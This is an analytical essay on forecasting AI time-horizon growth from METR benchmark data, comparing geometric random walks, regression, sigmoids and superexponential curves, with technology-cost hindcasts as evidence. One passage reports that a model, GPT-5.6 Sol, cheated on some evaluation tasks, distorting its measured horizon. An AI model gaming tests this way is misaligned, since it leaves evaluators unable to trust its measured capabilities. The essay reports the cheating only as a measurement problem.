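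Release delays that vary from model to model act like measurement error. A model released δ years later than usual appears too weak for its date by νδ on the log scale. If delays have a standard deviation of two months, the resulting error has a standard deviation of 0.28, about as large as the error in METR's measurements. This error from delays adds to the false volatility, and METR's intervals do not include it. The problem is worse when releases cluster, as with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were released six days apart.

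A steady change in delays biases the measured drift. If the typical delay grew from one month to six over 2.7 years, perhaps because safety testing took longer, the measured drift would be 15% too low, and a true doubling time of 151 days would appear to be 179 days. If delays shortened instead, progress would look faster than it was.

Some models never appear in the public series. METR limits its tracker to public models, but on 5 November 2026 it published an investigation of AI development inside Anthropic that covered three unreleased ones. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The investigation used Anthropic's version of the ECI and found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

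thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compares this with an earlier estimate of about 1.7, from before Anthropic's recent internal models were included. The change is small next to the width of the interval. The internal models matter more for the shape of the trend. The post argues that the public models alone could also fit a single jump at Anthropic's Claude Mythos with no lasting change in speed, whereas the internal models rule this out. Three models from one company are not much to base that on, but they show how a public series can hide the most recent part of a trend.

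### Changes in the measure itself

Revisions to a benchmark can change a trend without any new models. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. For GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 alone, the doubling time is 172 days with the old values and 151 with the new ones. Combining GPT-4's old value with Claude Opus 4.5's new one gives 167 days, which is not the doubling time on either set of tasks.

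The curve-fitting error that METR corrected in March 2026 also made growth look too fast. The unwanted penalty tended to shorten the horizons of weak models, which are mostly older, and lengthen those of strong ones. If the correction had lowered the last score in the five-model example by the full 20%, the doubling time would have risen from 151 days to 159.

The most capable models are the hardest to measure because the collection contains few tasks that they fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Even in the larger set, according to Metavert, only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours.

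For example, Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at 719 minutes, or about 12 hours, and Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. This corresponds to an s of about 0.66, although the interval is too lopsided for a normal distribution to describe it well. The Kalman filter from the earlier table, continued to this model, forecasts 7.4 hours. With the usual s of 0.3, the measurement would get a weight of 53% and raise the filter's estimate to 9.6 hours. With an s of 0.66, it gets a weight of 19% and the estimate is 8.2 hours.

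METR's own checks mostly lower the figure. Excluding the publicly available tasks reduces Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from RE-Bench, a group of just five machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the high scores legitimate. If GPT-4's horizon stays the same, excluding the public tasks lengthens the doubling time between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 from 138 days to 153.

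Errors in task lengths have a similar effect. Many of the tasks with the longest recorded times probably have times that are too long by chance, which inflates the horizons of models near the top of the range. To estimate this bias, METR added more noise to the task lengths, observed how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to no noise. This correction lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but had little effect on models before Claude Opus 4.5. METR stresses that the method is uncertain and cannot rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. The bias probably makes recent progress look faster than it was, because it mainly inflates the latest horizons.

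OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, Metavert reports, and METR's June 2026 estimate for the model was about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. If the series that starts with GPT-4 ended at this model, dated by METR's report, the doubling time would be 158 days, 117 days or less than 99 days, respectively.

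These three figures measure different things, so using a larger s or averaging them would not solve the problem. Counting cheating as failure is the natural choice for forecasting how much useful work AI models will do. But it may understate what GPT-5.6 Sol could have done by attempting the tasks honestly, so leaving the model out of the estimation is safer.

In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest evaluations of public models. The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked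 them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

Longer tasks should reduce the measurement error for the best models if METR can establish how long people take to complete them. If models do well on checkable tasks and badly on open-ended tasks that require judgement, a horizon that combines the two depends on the proportion of each. Forecasters would then have to score old and new models on the same mixture, or a change in the mixture would look like a change in the drift.

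## How forecast errors grow with the horizon

Even if every score were exact, a GBM forecast would still have errors because new shocks arrive after the forecast date and the forecaster can only estimate the drift. The shocks cause most of the error in short forecasts, but drift error grows faster with the horizon and causes most of the error in long ones.

### New shocks and drift error

Farmer and Lafond derive the size of the combined error for yearly data. They write μ for the log drift and K for the volatility, which are ν and σ here. Suppose a forecaster has m past yearly changes in the logarithm and predicts τ years ahead by adding τν̂ to the latest value. The logarithm will actually change by τν plus τ new yearly shocks, so the error is:

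error = τ(ν − ν̂) + the sum of τ new shocks

Each new shock has a variance of σ², so their sum has a variance of σ²τ. The drift estimate has a variance of σ²/m, and multiplying the drift error by τ multiplies its variance by τ². The estimate depends only on past shocks, which are independent of the new ones, so the two variances add up:

variance of the error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

Drift error accounts for half of the forecast variance when the horizon τ equals the length of the data m. With five years of data, it accounts for a sixth of the variance one year ahead, half at five years and four fifths at 20 years.

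The forecaster also has to estimate σ. Farmer and Lafond divide each squared error by the estimated variance σ̂², which lets them compare technologies with very different volatilities. An error of 0.3 on the log scale is enormous for the price of milk, with a volatility of 0.02, but ordinary for the cost of DNA sequencing, with a volatility of 0.83. The expected value of this normalised squared error is:

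(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The fraction comes from the uncertainty in σ̂². Under the model, (m − 1)σ̂²/σ² follows a chi-square distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, and the mean of its reciprocal is 1/(m − 3). Underestimates of the variance inflate the ratio more than overestimates reduce it, so the fraction is always above 1.

| Years ahead (τ) | Drift and volatility known | m = 16 | m = 5 |
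|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 7.6 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 18.8 | 60 |
| 20 | 20 | 51.9 | 200 |

For a forecast five years ahead with m = 5, new shocks contribute 5 and drift error contributes another 5, and the fraction doubles the total to 20. The typical error is the square root of 20, or about 4.5, times the estimated volatility, compared with 2.2 times if the forecaster knew both parameters.

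With m = 3, the expected value is infinite because the three changes are too often almost equal, which makes σ̂² almost zero and the ratio enormous. The forecast error itself has a finite variance, σ²(τ + τ²/3), and the forecaster can still calculate a prediction interval from Student's t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. But the average normalised error is useless as a test, so Farmer and Lafond use at least four changes.

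### Why the mean forecast diverges

The median forecast for the quantity itself is the latest value times e^(ν̂τ), and uncertainty about the parameters doesn't change it. The mean forecast also depends on the variance of the logarithm. If the forecaster knows σ but estimates the drift, the mean is the median times e^(σ²(τ + τ²/m)/2). Because this exponent contains τ², the mean eventually rises with the horizon even if the median falls steadily.

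DNA sequencing shows how soon this can happen. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the log of its cost has a drift of −0.84 a year and a volatility of 0.83, estimated from 12 yearly changes. The median forecast falls by 57% a year. The mean forecast falls for almost nine years, then rises, and is back at its starting level after about 17. It rises because there is a small probability that the true drift is much less favourable than the estimate, which would make the cost far higher after many years.

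If the forecaster also has to estimate the volatility, the mean is infinite even one year ahead. The logarithm then has a t distribution, whose tails shrink too slowly to offset the growth of the exponential function. The average from a simulation is still finite, but it depends on the most extreme path drawn and doesn't converge as the number of paths increases. Farmer and Lafond therefore forecast the median cost.

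### The test on technology costs

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts, which are forecasts made as if from a past date and checked against what followed. They gathered cost series for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose improvement was statistically significant. For each possible starting year, they estimated the drift and volatility from the five changes before it and forecast every later year in the series, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 hindcasts.

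The number of hindcasts makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A long series allows far more starting years and horizons than a short one, so the 79-year series for US milk supplies about a fifth of the hindcasts. Chemicals and metals make up 39 of the 53 technologies. Hindcasts from neighbouring years share most of their data, so their errors are not independent. To allow for this overlap, Farmer and Lafond simulated many artificial data sets with the same structure and checked whether the real errors fell within the simulated range. They found similar results when they weighted every technology equally and when they randomly dropped half of them.

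Errors grew with the horizon τ roughly in proportion to τ + τ²/m, as the formula predicts. They shrank about as much as expected when the estimation window m grew from 4 changes to 16. If drifts had changed often, old data would have been misleading and longer windows would have helped less. Using all the available history was therefore the best choice for these technologies.

However, the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple random walk predicted. Fatter-tailed shocks could not explain this, because they mainly increase errors at short horizons. Progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast at long horizons. This bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead, and the evidence for longer horizons comes from fewer technologies.

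### Shocks that carry over

To account for the larger errors, Farmer and Lafond allowed each year's shock to affect the next year's change as well:

change in year t = ν + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

Here vₜ is the new shock and θ is the autocorrelation parameter. With θ = 0.63, a shock that lowers the log cost by 0.10 this year lowers it by another 0.063 next year, so its total effect is 1.63 times its first-year effect. This value of θ matched the forecast errors well at almost all horizons.

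Positive autocorrelation increases the normalised errors in two ways. For forecasts five years ahead with m = 5, it raises the expected squared error by about 60% for a given yearly variance. It also makes neighbouring changes more alike, so five changes vary less and the estimated variance is on average 18% too low. Together, these effects roughly double the normalised squared error.

The value θ = 0.63 is less certain than the fit suggests, because Farmer and Lafond chose it to match the same errors they used to judge it. Estimating θ separately for each technology gave an average of only about 0.25, which was inconsistent with the errors. The 0.63 may therefore compensate for something the model leaves out, such as occasional changes in drift. Farmer and Lafond say they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified.

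Some of the autocorrelation may also come from how the data were recorded. Many of the costs are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk over each year makes neighbouring changes correlated even if the underlying shocks are independent. For a continuous random walk, the correlation is 0.25, which corresponds to a θ of about 0.27. Averaging could explain the typical estimate for a single technology, but not the θ of 0.63 needed to match the forecast errors.

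The same equation also connects GBM to log-linear regression. The lasting effect of a shock is 1 + θ times its original size. If θ = 0, the whole shock persists, as in a geometric random walk. If θ = −1, the next change cancels the shock, so deviations from the trend are temporary, as in the regression. Adding independent measurement error to a random walk gives a θ between −1 and 0.

### Later evidence and the solar forecast

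Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, extended the method to 51 products and technologies and reported that it worked reasonably well. Their model links the fall in cost to cumulative production instead of time. If X is the yearly change in the logarithm of cumulative production, the error variance is:

σ²(τ + (sum of future X)²/(sum of past X²))

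When production grows at a steady rate, the second term becomes τ²/m again. Costs and production then both follow smooth exponentials, and forecasts based on production are about as accurate as forecasts based on time. Production data help more if past growth varied a lot, because it is then easier to see how costs respond to production.

The result has an analogue in AI, with computing power in place of production. If computing power grew steadily in the past, using it to forecast scores would not improve accuracy as long as that growth continued. If its growth were expected to halve, the forecaster could lower the predicted growth of the score accordingly, and the τ² term would fall to a quarter. But Lafond and colleagues assume that future production is known, and a real forecast would also need to include the uncertainty about future computing power.

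Both tests come from overlapping groups of researchers. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of this work at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking.

Farmer and Lafond also published a forecast of solar module prices, which can be checked against later data. They expected the price to fall about 10% a year from $0.82 per watt in 2013, with a 5% chance that it would be at or above that level in 2030. They used 33 yearly changes, a volatility of 0.15 and θ = 0.63. For 2025, these inputs give a median of 25 cents and a 95% interval from 5 cents to $1.23, in 2013 dollars. Adjusting for US inflation of about 37% raises the median to 34 cents and the interval to between 7 cents and $1.68.

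The forecast's accuracy depends on the market. pv magazine's *Solar panel prices increase nearly 5% as China tightens oversight* (2025) gives a Chinese export price of 8.6 cents in August 2025, about a quarter of the forecast median. The model assigned a probability of about 5% to a price that low or lower. S&P Global reports an average of 33 cents for modules delivered in the United States in early December 2025, almost exactly the median. The American price had risen from 24.6 cents in July, as new tariffs and duties took effect, so its agreement with the forecast is partly due to trade policy.

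Neither 2025 price continues the original series. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) joins Farmer and Lafond's data to later figures, but from 2010 it uses benchmark prices for modules sold in Europe. Both prices are inside the 95% interval, but this only weakly supports the model because the top of the interval is about 25 times the bottom.

The forecast also assumes that solar prices will keep falling at the same average rate. Dardour and Zamora (2026) report that the cost of solar electricity, which includes much more than modules, had fallen by 89% since 2010 but did not fall in 2025. They describe the costs of solar and onshore wind as levelling off. One flat year on its own is little evidence of levelling off, because with a log drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15, module prices have about a 25% chance of not falling in any given year.

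### What carries over to AI benchmarks

The two terms in the error formula apply to any series that follows GBM, including time horizons. For irregular releases, however, the forecaster has to replace m with two different numbers. The drift error depends on the observation span T, while the uncertainty in the volatility depends on the number of steps n. The normalised squared error becomes:

(n − 1)/(n − 3) × (τ + τ²/T)

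The five METR models from the earlier example give four steps over 2.7 years. One year ahead, the expected value is 3 × 1.37, or 4.1. With three steps, it would be infinite. The series of eleven records has ten steps over the same span, which lowers the expected value to 1.8.

The value θ = 0.63 used for technology costs does not apply to AI benchmark scores. It describes how one yearly change affects the next, but the gaps between the five AI models range from 51 days to almost two years. AI scores also come from individual tests, so they lack the correlation that yearly averaging creates. Their measurement errors shift θ towards negative values. Doubling the squared errors of an AI forecast because this was necessary for technology costs would therefore be arbitrary.

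The choice of technologies also limits what the test can show about AI. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 series without significant improvement, including crude oil, sugar and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They selected using each full series, including years that the hindcasts were supposed to predict, so they relied on information that a forecaster at the time would not have had. The test therefore measures the errors for technologies that did improve, but gives little information about the risk that an improving technology will stop improving. AI forecasters face a similar problem if they choose a benchmark because its scores have risen quickly.

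The link between fast improvement and high volatility may also hold for AI benchmark scores. The improvement rate explained 87% of the variation in volatility in the straight-line fit. Farmer and Lafond suggest that investors may accept more risk in exchange for faster progress, or that rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations. If either explanation applies to AI, fast growth in scores should come with wide forecast ranges, though how wide is uncertain.

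### A one-year forecast from five models

The noise assumptions greatly affect the width of the prediction interval in a forecast from the five METR models, but barely affect the median. Claude Opus 4.5, the last of the five, came out on 24 November 2025 with a time horizon of 320 minutes (5.3 hours). For a date one year later, log-linear regression gives a median of 27 hours with a 95% prediction interval of 9 to 80 hours, while GBM gives a median of 28 hours with an interval of 1.7 to 470 hours.

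The medians differ slightly because GBM starts from the latest score of 320 minutes, while the regression starts from its fitted line, which stands at 303 minutes on that date. The intervals differ mainly because of the variance of the logarithm:

| Source of variance | Regression | GBM |
|---|---|---|
| New noise | 0.058 | 0.567 |
| Error in the fitted line or drift | 0.057 | 0.210 |
| Total | 0.115 | 0.777 |

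In a forecast one year ahead, the new noise in the regression is a single temporary deviation from the trend, which would be just as large ten years ahead, whereas under GBM it is a full year of accumulated shocks.

The cost of estimating the parameters becomes clear if one assumes that some of them are known:

| Model | 95% interval one year ahead |
|---|---|
| Regression, line and noise estimated | 9 to 80 hours |
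| GBM, drift and volatility known | 6.5 to 124 hours |
| GBM, drift estimated, volatility known | 5.1 to 160 hours |
| GBM, drift and volatility estimated | 1.7 to 470 hours |

GBM gives a wider interval than the regression even if the forecaster knows the drift and volatility exactly. Having to estimate the drift widens the interval a little, and estimating the volatility from only four steps widens it much more, because the t distribution then replaces the normal distribution.

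The GBM interval is also very sensitive to one measurement. Without Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it is 14 to 59 hours, which is narrower than the regression's interval with all five models included. Adding models doesn't necessarily narrow the GBM interval. The eleven-record series gives about 1.3 to 610 hours, because its higher volatility estimate outweighs the benefit of the extra steps.

A state-space model, which separates volatility from measurement error, gives an intermediate result. With a volatility of 0.5 and a measurement error of 0.3, the median is 29 hours and the interval for the measured time horizon is 7 to 125 hours. This interval is probably more reasonable than either extreme, but the model treats both noise values as known, and the five scores can do little to confirm them.

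The forecast intervals of the two original models diverge quickly as the horizon grows. Two years ahead, the regression gives a median of 144 hours and an interval of 38 to 549 hours. GBM gives a median of 151 hours and an interval of 1.7 to about 13,000 hours, or more than six working years. The regression interval also widens with the horizon, because an error in the slope matters more further ahead, but the regression's noise does not accumulate as GBM's does.

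The lower end of the GBM interval is below the starting value of 5.3 hours, and the model gives an 8% chance that the time horizon will be shorter after a year. A record cannot fall, so the lower end of a forecast for the record cannot be below 5.3 hours.

A measured time horizon of 100 hours after one year would be outside the regression interval but well inside the GBM interval. However, the tasks behind these five scores are too short to reliably measure a horizon that long, or even one as long as the median forecasts.

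## Whether the data show exponential growth

GBM and log-linear regression fit an exponential to any data, so testing for exponential growth requires fitting other curves to the same scores. When analysts did this with METR's time horizons, several curves fitted about as well as the exponential but gave very different forecasts.

### The rival curves

The table gives five possible curves for a time horizon H at time t, where t is in years. The other letters are constants that the analyst estimates from the data.

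| Curve | Formula | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | ln H = a + bt | Constant |
| Quadratic in the logarithm | ln H = a + bt + ct² | Keeps shortening if c is positive, but never reaches zero |
| Power law in the logarithm | ln H = a + bt^k | Shortens if k is above 1, lengthens if k is below 1 |
| Sigmoid | H = γ/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))) | Lengthens, with no more doublings once H passes γ/2 |
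| Finite-time singularity | H = A/(tₛ − t)^q | Shrinks to zero at time tₛ, when H becomes infinite |

The sigmoid is the logistic curve applied to the time horizon itself. The horizon's yearly gain in minutes grows until the inflection point t₀, when the horizon is half its ceiling γ, and shrinks after that. Early growth looks exponential, as it does for a percentage score whose logit rises linearly over time.

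Growth towards a finite-time singularity is also called hyperbolic growth. Each doubling takes 2^(−1/q) times as long as the one before (half as long if q is 1), so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

The next table shows how slowly these curves separate. Each starts with a horizon of 5 hours and an initial growth rate that would double it in five months. The sigmoid has a ceiling of 40 hours, the quadratic has c = 0.2, and the power law has k = 1.5 and began three years earlier. In the singularity curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

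| Curve | After 1 year (hours) | After 2 years (hours) | After 3 years (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 20 | 35 | 39 |
| Exponential | 26 | 139 | 735 |
| Power law | 30 | 231 | 2,190 |
| Quadratic | 32 | 310 | 4,450 |
| Singularity | 34 | 516 | 57,500 |

After one year, the highest curve is only 1.7 times the lowest. METR puts the usual error in a single measurement at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models, so it would be hard to tell the curves apart using one new score. After three years, the highest curve is almost 1,500 times the lowest.

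### Four shapes that fit equally well

The Bayesian reanalysis *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* compares four shapes for the trend on METR's newer set of tasks. It estimates the AI models' horizons and the trend together, rather than in two steps as METR does, using a type of statistical model developed for educational exams. Each AI model has an ability and each task has a difficulty, which rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task but also varies randomly between tasks of the same length.

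Ability then follows one of four curves over time. The first is a straight line, which means the time horizon grows exponentially, because ability corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon. The others are a quadratic, a power law and a saturating curve, which puts a ceiling on ability. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches two horizons at 50% success, with the 95% interval in brackets. The longer horizon, 125 years, is a possible threshold for AI that can fully automate coding.

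| Shape of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

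Going from one month to 125 years takes about 10.6 doublings. The average doubling time over that range is 4.4 months for the linear trend, 2.7 for the power law and 2.4 for the quadratic. The linear and quadratic trends reach the one-month mark ten months apart and the 125-year mark 31 months apart.

The data give little reason to prefer any of the four models over the others. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differ by at most about six points, and their predicted success rates are about equally accurate. The choice therefore depends mainly on the forecaster's prior beliefs, as did the reanalysis's date for a finite-time singularity.

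One result that seems to count against a slowdown depends on the choice of curve. The power law allows growth to be faster or slower than exponential, and its fitted exponent was high enough for the author to conclude that the data do not support slower-than-exponential growth. But a power law that slows down does so throughout the whole period, whereas a saturating curve, which fitted about as well as the others, can follow the past trend closely and flatten later.

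A METR researcher objected that the reanalysis left out the older data, which go back to GPT-2 in 2019. The researcher expected most of the shapes to fit the longer record badly, and the linear trend and a power law that curves only slightly upwards to fit it best. The author refitted all four shapes to METR's old and new data together, and their scores differed by even less than before, at most about three points. The trend visibly bends shortly before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and no single smooth curve fits the bend well. The longer record therefore did not settle which shape fits best, and the author still prefers to use only the newer data.

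The definition of success matters too, though less than the shape of the trend. An 80% horizon can refer to a task of average difficulty for its length or to a random task of that length. The second definition gives a much shorter horizon, because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate more than easy ones raise it. With a linear trend, the horizon reaches 125 years in December 2032 under the first definition and in August 2034 under the second. With a quadratic trend and the first definition, it reaches 125 years in February 2030.

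METR staff questioned how large the gap between the two definitions is. For a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5, the reanalysis gave an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes under one definition and about 5 minutes under the other, while METR's own figure was 42 minutes. The reanalysis also treats the human times as exactly known, so its intervals are too narrow.

### A sigmoid with its inflection in the past

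METR's 2025 paper also considered a sigmoid but placed its inflection point far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) dispute this in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a sigmoid to the 50% horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. On that curve, horizons would already be growing by fewer minutes each month.

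The paper charts the curve without stating its ceiling, but one can estimate the ceiling because a sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. On METR's original tasks, o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes in December 2024 and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes in August 2025. A straight line between them reaches 113 minutes on 6 June 2025, the inflection date, so the ceiling is about 226 minutes, or 3.8 hours. It cannot be above about 5.3 hours, because the curve would then miss GPT-5's horizon by more than the paper's total error allows.

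Later models exceeded this estimate. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the data, and METR estimated its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks. This result alone is weak evidence against the sigmoid, because its 95% interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours.

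METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview on its larger set of tasks, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the estimated ceiling by the same percentage gives 5.8 hours, about half of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon and little more than a third of the minimum for Claude Mythos Preview. METR's separate corrections for public tasks and for errors in task lengths each reduce Claude Opus 4.6's horizon to between 7 and 8 hours, still above the raised ceiling.

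These results are strong evidence against that particular curve, but not against sigmoids in general, because an analyst could fit a new sigmoid to the longer series, with a higher ceiling and a later inflection. The ceiling is hard to estimate from the data until growth has clearly slowed.

Forecasters have often predicted too soon that growth would level off. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* cites solar power, where official forecasts repeatedly predicted a levelling off that did not come. The essay accepts that such trends must flatten eventually. Its examples were chosen to illustrate premature forecasts, so they cannot show how often a forecast of flattening is right.

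### Several technologies, each with its own ceiling

Ge and colleagues also propose a reason for expecting a plateau. They divide the capability of an AI model into a base part, which comes from training on large amounts of data, and a reasoning part, which comes from training the model to work through problems step by step. The two parts multiply:

H = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base part and the reasoning part each follow their own sigmoid over time, and the reasoning part is zero for models without reasoning training. In the fitted version, the base part reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning part on 6 June 2026. Reasoning therefore kept the total growing after the base part began to flatten, but the total would flatten too without another breakthrough of similar size.

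A theorem in the paper describes a simplified version, the product of k sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point, continues to grow until the last one, and then flattens. Ge and colleagues conclude that growth from a series of technologies can look exponential until the last technology levels off.

The growth rate does not stay constant, however. In the simplified version, it is roughly proportional to the number of technologies that have not yet flattened. With three technologies, it falls from 3 to 2 to 1 to zero, in arbitrary units, so the doubling time lengthens with each step. By contrast, METR's doubling times have, if anything, become shorter.

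The fitted version can avoid this problem because of the 1 in its formula. Each technology has almost no effect before it takes off, then raises the growth rate for a while, and finally leaves a permanent multiplier. A steady supply of such technologies could keep growth close to exponential for as long as new ones arrived. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that past scores cannot show whether new ones will keep arriving.

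Their product model stays close to METR's original exponential projection until about July 2026. A doubling time of seven months, starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes on the larger set of tasks, gives about 10.5 hours by then. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours, so both projections were probably too low even before they were supposed to separate.

The paper says that continued exponential growth is plausible, that there was too little data to test the curves on results that weren't used to fit them, and that its models have more parameters than METR's. It also notes that nobody has established that base and reasoning capabilities multiply. The later conference version has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract still says the goal is to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

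### Why fitting minutes and fitting logarithms give different answers

METR reached a different conclusion about the sigmoid from Ge and colleagues, partly because they measured errors differently. METR fits its trend to the logarithms of the horizons, so the same percentage error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted their single sigmoid to the horizons in minutes, so the newest models, which have the longest horizons, dominate the fit.

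Suppose a curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of 1 minute instead of the measured 2 seconds, and misses GPT-5's 138 minutes by 10%. In minutes, the squared error is about 0.9 for GPT-2 and 190 for GPT-5. In natural logarithms, it is about 11.6 for GPT-2 and 0.01 for GPT-5. A fit in minutes will therefore be off by a factor of 30 for GPT-2 if that brings it slightly closer to GPT-5's measured horizon.

Fitting the logarithm of the horizon is better if measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon, as METR's intervals suggest. GPT-4's interval spans about 5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's spans more than 18 hours. A fit in minutes penalizes an error of a given number of minutes equally for both models, so the least precise measurements influence the fit most, and a few of them can create an apparent inflection.

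Fitting logarithms has a disadvantage too, because it gives a lot of weight to early models that METR measured on very short tasks. Whether GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 or 3 seconds makes a large difference on a log scale, although METR argues that it hardly changes the long-run slope.

The choice also affects how well each curve appears to fit. Ge and colleagues report these average squared errors, in minutes:

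| Curve | What the fit optimised | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | Error in minutes | 27 |
| Base and reasoning sigmoids | Probability of the task results | 204 |
| METR's exponential | Error in the logarithm | 340 |
| Base and reasoning exponentials | Probability of the task results | 2,875 |

The single sigmoid has an advantage because it is the only curve in the table fitted to minimise the error in minutes. The model with two exponentials, in the last row, can come arbitrarily close to a single exponential like METR's if its reasoning part shrinks towards zero, so fitting it to minimise this error would have given an error no larger than that of METR's curve. Its error is more than eight times as large because it was not fitted that way. The table is therefore weak evidence about which shape is right, and Ge and colleagues call the comparison unfair.

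The same problem affected an argument for much faster growth. After GPT-5's release, an analyst fitted hyperbolic curves to METR's horizons and found much smaller errors than with an exponential. The fitted singularity was in November 2025 with q = 1 and in May 2026 with q = 2.

Another analyst then noticed that the hyperbolic curves had been fitted to the horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms. With q = 2, the total squared error was 0.21 for the hyperbola and 1.29 for the exponential. Refitting the exponential to the horizons reduced its error to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The exponential also fitted better when both curves were fitted to the logarithms. The first analyst accepted the correction. Both dates on which the hyperbolas reached infinity have since passed, and METR's horizons are still finite.

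The correction removed the evidence for hyperbolic growth, but it did not establish that growth was exponential. The second analyst also found that a double exponential, whose growth rate grows exponentially, was almost indistinguishable from an exponential over the period of the data. A sigmoid seemed to fit just as well.

### The argument for faster-than-exponential growth

Some forecasters expect growth to speed up for reasons that do not depend on the fit. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when AI would be able to do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland gave exponential growth a probability of 45%, superexponential growth 45% and subexponential growth 10%. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%, respectively.

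In their superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. This is a finite-time singularity with q of about 6.6. If the first doubling takes T₁ and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, the time until the horizon becomes infinite is:

T₁(1 + d + d² + …) = T₁/(1 − d)

With T₁ = 4.5 months and d = 0.9, this is 45 months.

An AI model has an infinite time horizon if it succeeds often enough on tasks of every length that people can complete. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) argues that an AI model much better than people at every kind of coding task would probably have one. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if developers can build such a model with a finite amount of computing power and better algorithms, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

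The response illustrates this with human coders who work 100 times as fast as normal, and so have time for 100 attempts at any task. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success and the coders could recognise a correct result, they would succeed 87% of the time, however long the task was. The independence assumption matters because a coder who lacks a necessary skill may fail all 100 attempts.

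A second argument is that the skills needed change as tasks get longer. Going from 1-minute to 2-minute tasks may depend mostly on specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks would depend mostly on planning, dividing up the work and correcting mistakes. These general skills help with many long tasks, so improving them could produce several doublings in quick succession.

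titotal, a physicist who reviewed the forecast, replied that many curves fit the data and that the recent speed-up was probably a temporary blip or a new, faster exponential. The forecasters agreed that the speed-up was weak evidence and said that they relied mainly on the conceptual arguments. Critics also doubt that longer tasks become easier for AI models, because there are far fewer worked examples of year-long projects to train on than of short tasks.

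titotal also pointed out that the formula for the singularity does not contain the current horizon. With the same T₁ and d, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The forecasters answered that the doubling time should depend on the horizon already reached, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. This makes the curve consistent, but it also means that the forecast depends heavily on knowing how the doubling time changes with the horizon.

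The argument from infinite horizons implies that growth must eventually speed up, but it doesn't show whether this has started or how fast it will happen. Lifland's intuition was that the effect would become substantial for tasks lasting weeks to months, which are longer than METR's tasks. His rough comparisons of task difficulty implied a d of 0.93 between hours and weeks, and 0.7 between weeks and years. The forecasters used a median d of 0.92 in their next model.

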